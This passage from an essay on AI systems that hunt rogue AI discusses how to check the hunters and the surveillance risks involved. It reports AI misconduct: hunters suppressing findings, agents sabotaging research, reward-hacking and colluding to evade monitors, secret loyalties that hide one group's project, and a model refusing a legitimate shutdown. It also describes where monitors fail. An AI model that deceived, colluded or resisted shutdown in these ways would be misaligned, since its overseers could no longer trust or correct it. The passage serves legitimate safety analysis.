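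**Planted test cases.** Airport scanners sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a real bag's X-ray to see whether the screener notices. Managers could test the hunters with simulated escaped models in the same way. If the hunters suppress a share q of real findings and treat the planted cases like real ones, the chance that n planted cases expose the problem is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the hunters hide 10% of their findings, the managers need to plant 29 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. If the hunters hide 1%, the managers need 299. At six minutes per case and $35 an hour, the AI labour for 299 cases would cost only about $1,050. Making the cases realistic would cost much more, and the test proves little if the hunters can tell the planted cases from real ones.

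**Human spot checks.** In Shenoy and colleagues' study, a human expert conducted 10 safety research projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Human auditors had 90 minutes and AI help to examine each version. They fully identified only 17% of the planted faults and could barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones. Claude Fable 5.1, which could not run experiments, fully identified 32%.

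One human audit scored 22% on average and two audits together scored 34%, with half credit for partly identified faults. The second audit would cost about $90 at the median analyst's wage of $60 an hour. People should find it easier to check whether a log supports a finding than to check a whole research project, but they will probably still miss a lot.

**AI review panels and internal probes.** *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave three AI reviewers the full records of 33 cheating runs that had evaded earlier checks. The reviewers caught 21 and raised no false alarms in 38 honest runs. A probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, can also look for agents secretly working together. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a probe caught 93% of attempts while the agents were still talking, with an actual false-alarm rate of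 0.8%. If one discussion in 10,000 involved collusion, only about 1% of the probe's alarms would be real. Defenders would also need access to the model's internals and need to readjust the probe for each new task.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Hunters that report everything faithfully could still do great harm if the people in charge misused them. A force that can search every network for rogue AI can also search for journalists' sources, political opponents and a rival company's plans.

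Bostrom gives the best-known argument for accepting such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. For example, if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials, and one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities, so governments would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand.

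Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. The system blurs intimate images and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that such a system could help a despot. But he argues that if a black ball appears, a society without strong preventive policing and global governance may not survive it.

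Hunting rogue AI would require much less surveillance than this as long as dangerous training needs large data centres. Inspectors could monitor tens of thousands of buildings rather than eight billion people. But as training methods improve and the work fits on less hardware, the search would have to move into ordinary offices and eventually homes, and surveillance would become more intrusive as the case for it grew stronger.

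### The case against

The economist Bryan Caplan had already made an opposing case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), arguing that a lasting world dictatorship would itself be a catastrophe and that better surveillance would help it survive. Past regimes weakened partly because new leaders changed course and citizens could compare their lives with those in freer countries. A world government with total surveillance might face neither pressure. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That number is a personal guess, but surveillance meant to prevent a permanent disaster could still help create a lasting dictatorship.

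Intruders can also take over a surveillance system, as Buterin warns. In 2004 and 2005, someone used the built-in wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to calls on about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Authorised users break the rules too. A US court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database of intercepted communications, some for information about donors to a congressional campaign.

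AI would remove a practical limit on such abuse, the need for staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people. At the DeepSeek price of $0.19 an hour, AI copies could work the same number of hours for about $36 million a year. At $35 an hour, the same hours would cost $6.6 billion, which a large government could still afford.

Human staff can refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march and did not shoot at them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They also warn that somebody could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then deploy. AI hunters with such a loyalty could hide one group's rogue project while exposing everybody else's.

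Designers therefore have to decide when hunters should disobey. Hunters that obey every order are dangerous under a dictator, but hunters that refuse orders they consider wrong might refuse a legitimate shutdown, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If hunters were allowed to refuse openly, but never to deceive or sabotage, people could at least see the disagreement and respond.

A similar question is whether hunters should report other offences they find. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to expose wrongdoing, even though this breaks a duty of privacy or secrecy. An agent working inside one company might well need that freedom. But if hunters with access to every network reported every offence they found, a search for rogue AI would turn into general policing.

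### Revealing only rule-breaking

Some methods, such as using drug-sniffing dogs, can tell investigators little more than whether a rule has been broken. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that letting a dog smell luggage was not a search, partly because the dog shows only whether drugs are present and nobody has to open the bag. An outside power meter that detects only the rhythm of training is similar, since it does not show what the model is learning.

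In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The fingerprint commits the developer to those weights without revealing them. Inspectors could later repeat selected parts of the recorded training to check that the calculations lead from one fingerprint to the next. This could prove how much training took place, but only on chips that inspectors know about.

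A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a calculation followed the rules while keeping the model secret. The main obstacle is the time these proofs take. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, while a modern chip can perform the pass itself in about a second. Proving a whole training run this way would be far too slow.

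As a cheaper compromise, an AI copy could read private records inside a cloud company, send out only a verdict, and then be deleted along with its notes. A human officer who read the same records could not be made to forget them. If the second check in the earlier search of cloud accounts took place inside the company, outsiders would see the names of about 100 innocent customers instead of 10,000. The company would need some assurance that the copies were running the agreed software and could send out nothing but their verdicts.

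Whoever controls the hunters could still change the rule for what they flag. The same copies that flag accounts running a stolen model could flag accounts that criticise the government. Publishing the rule and recording every search would make such a change easier to notice. Requiring approval from a court, the companies and more than one country would make the rule harder to change, but would also slow legitimate updates when rogue developers changed their methods.
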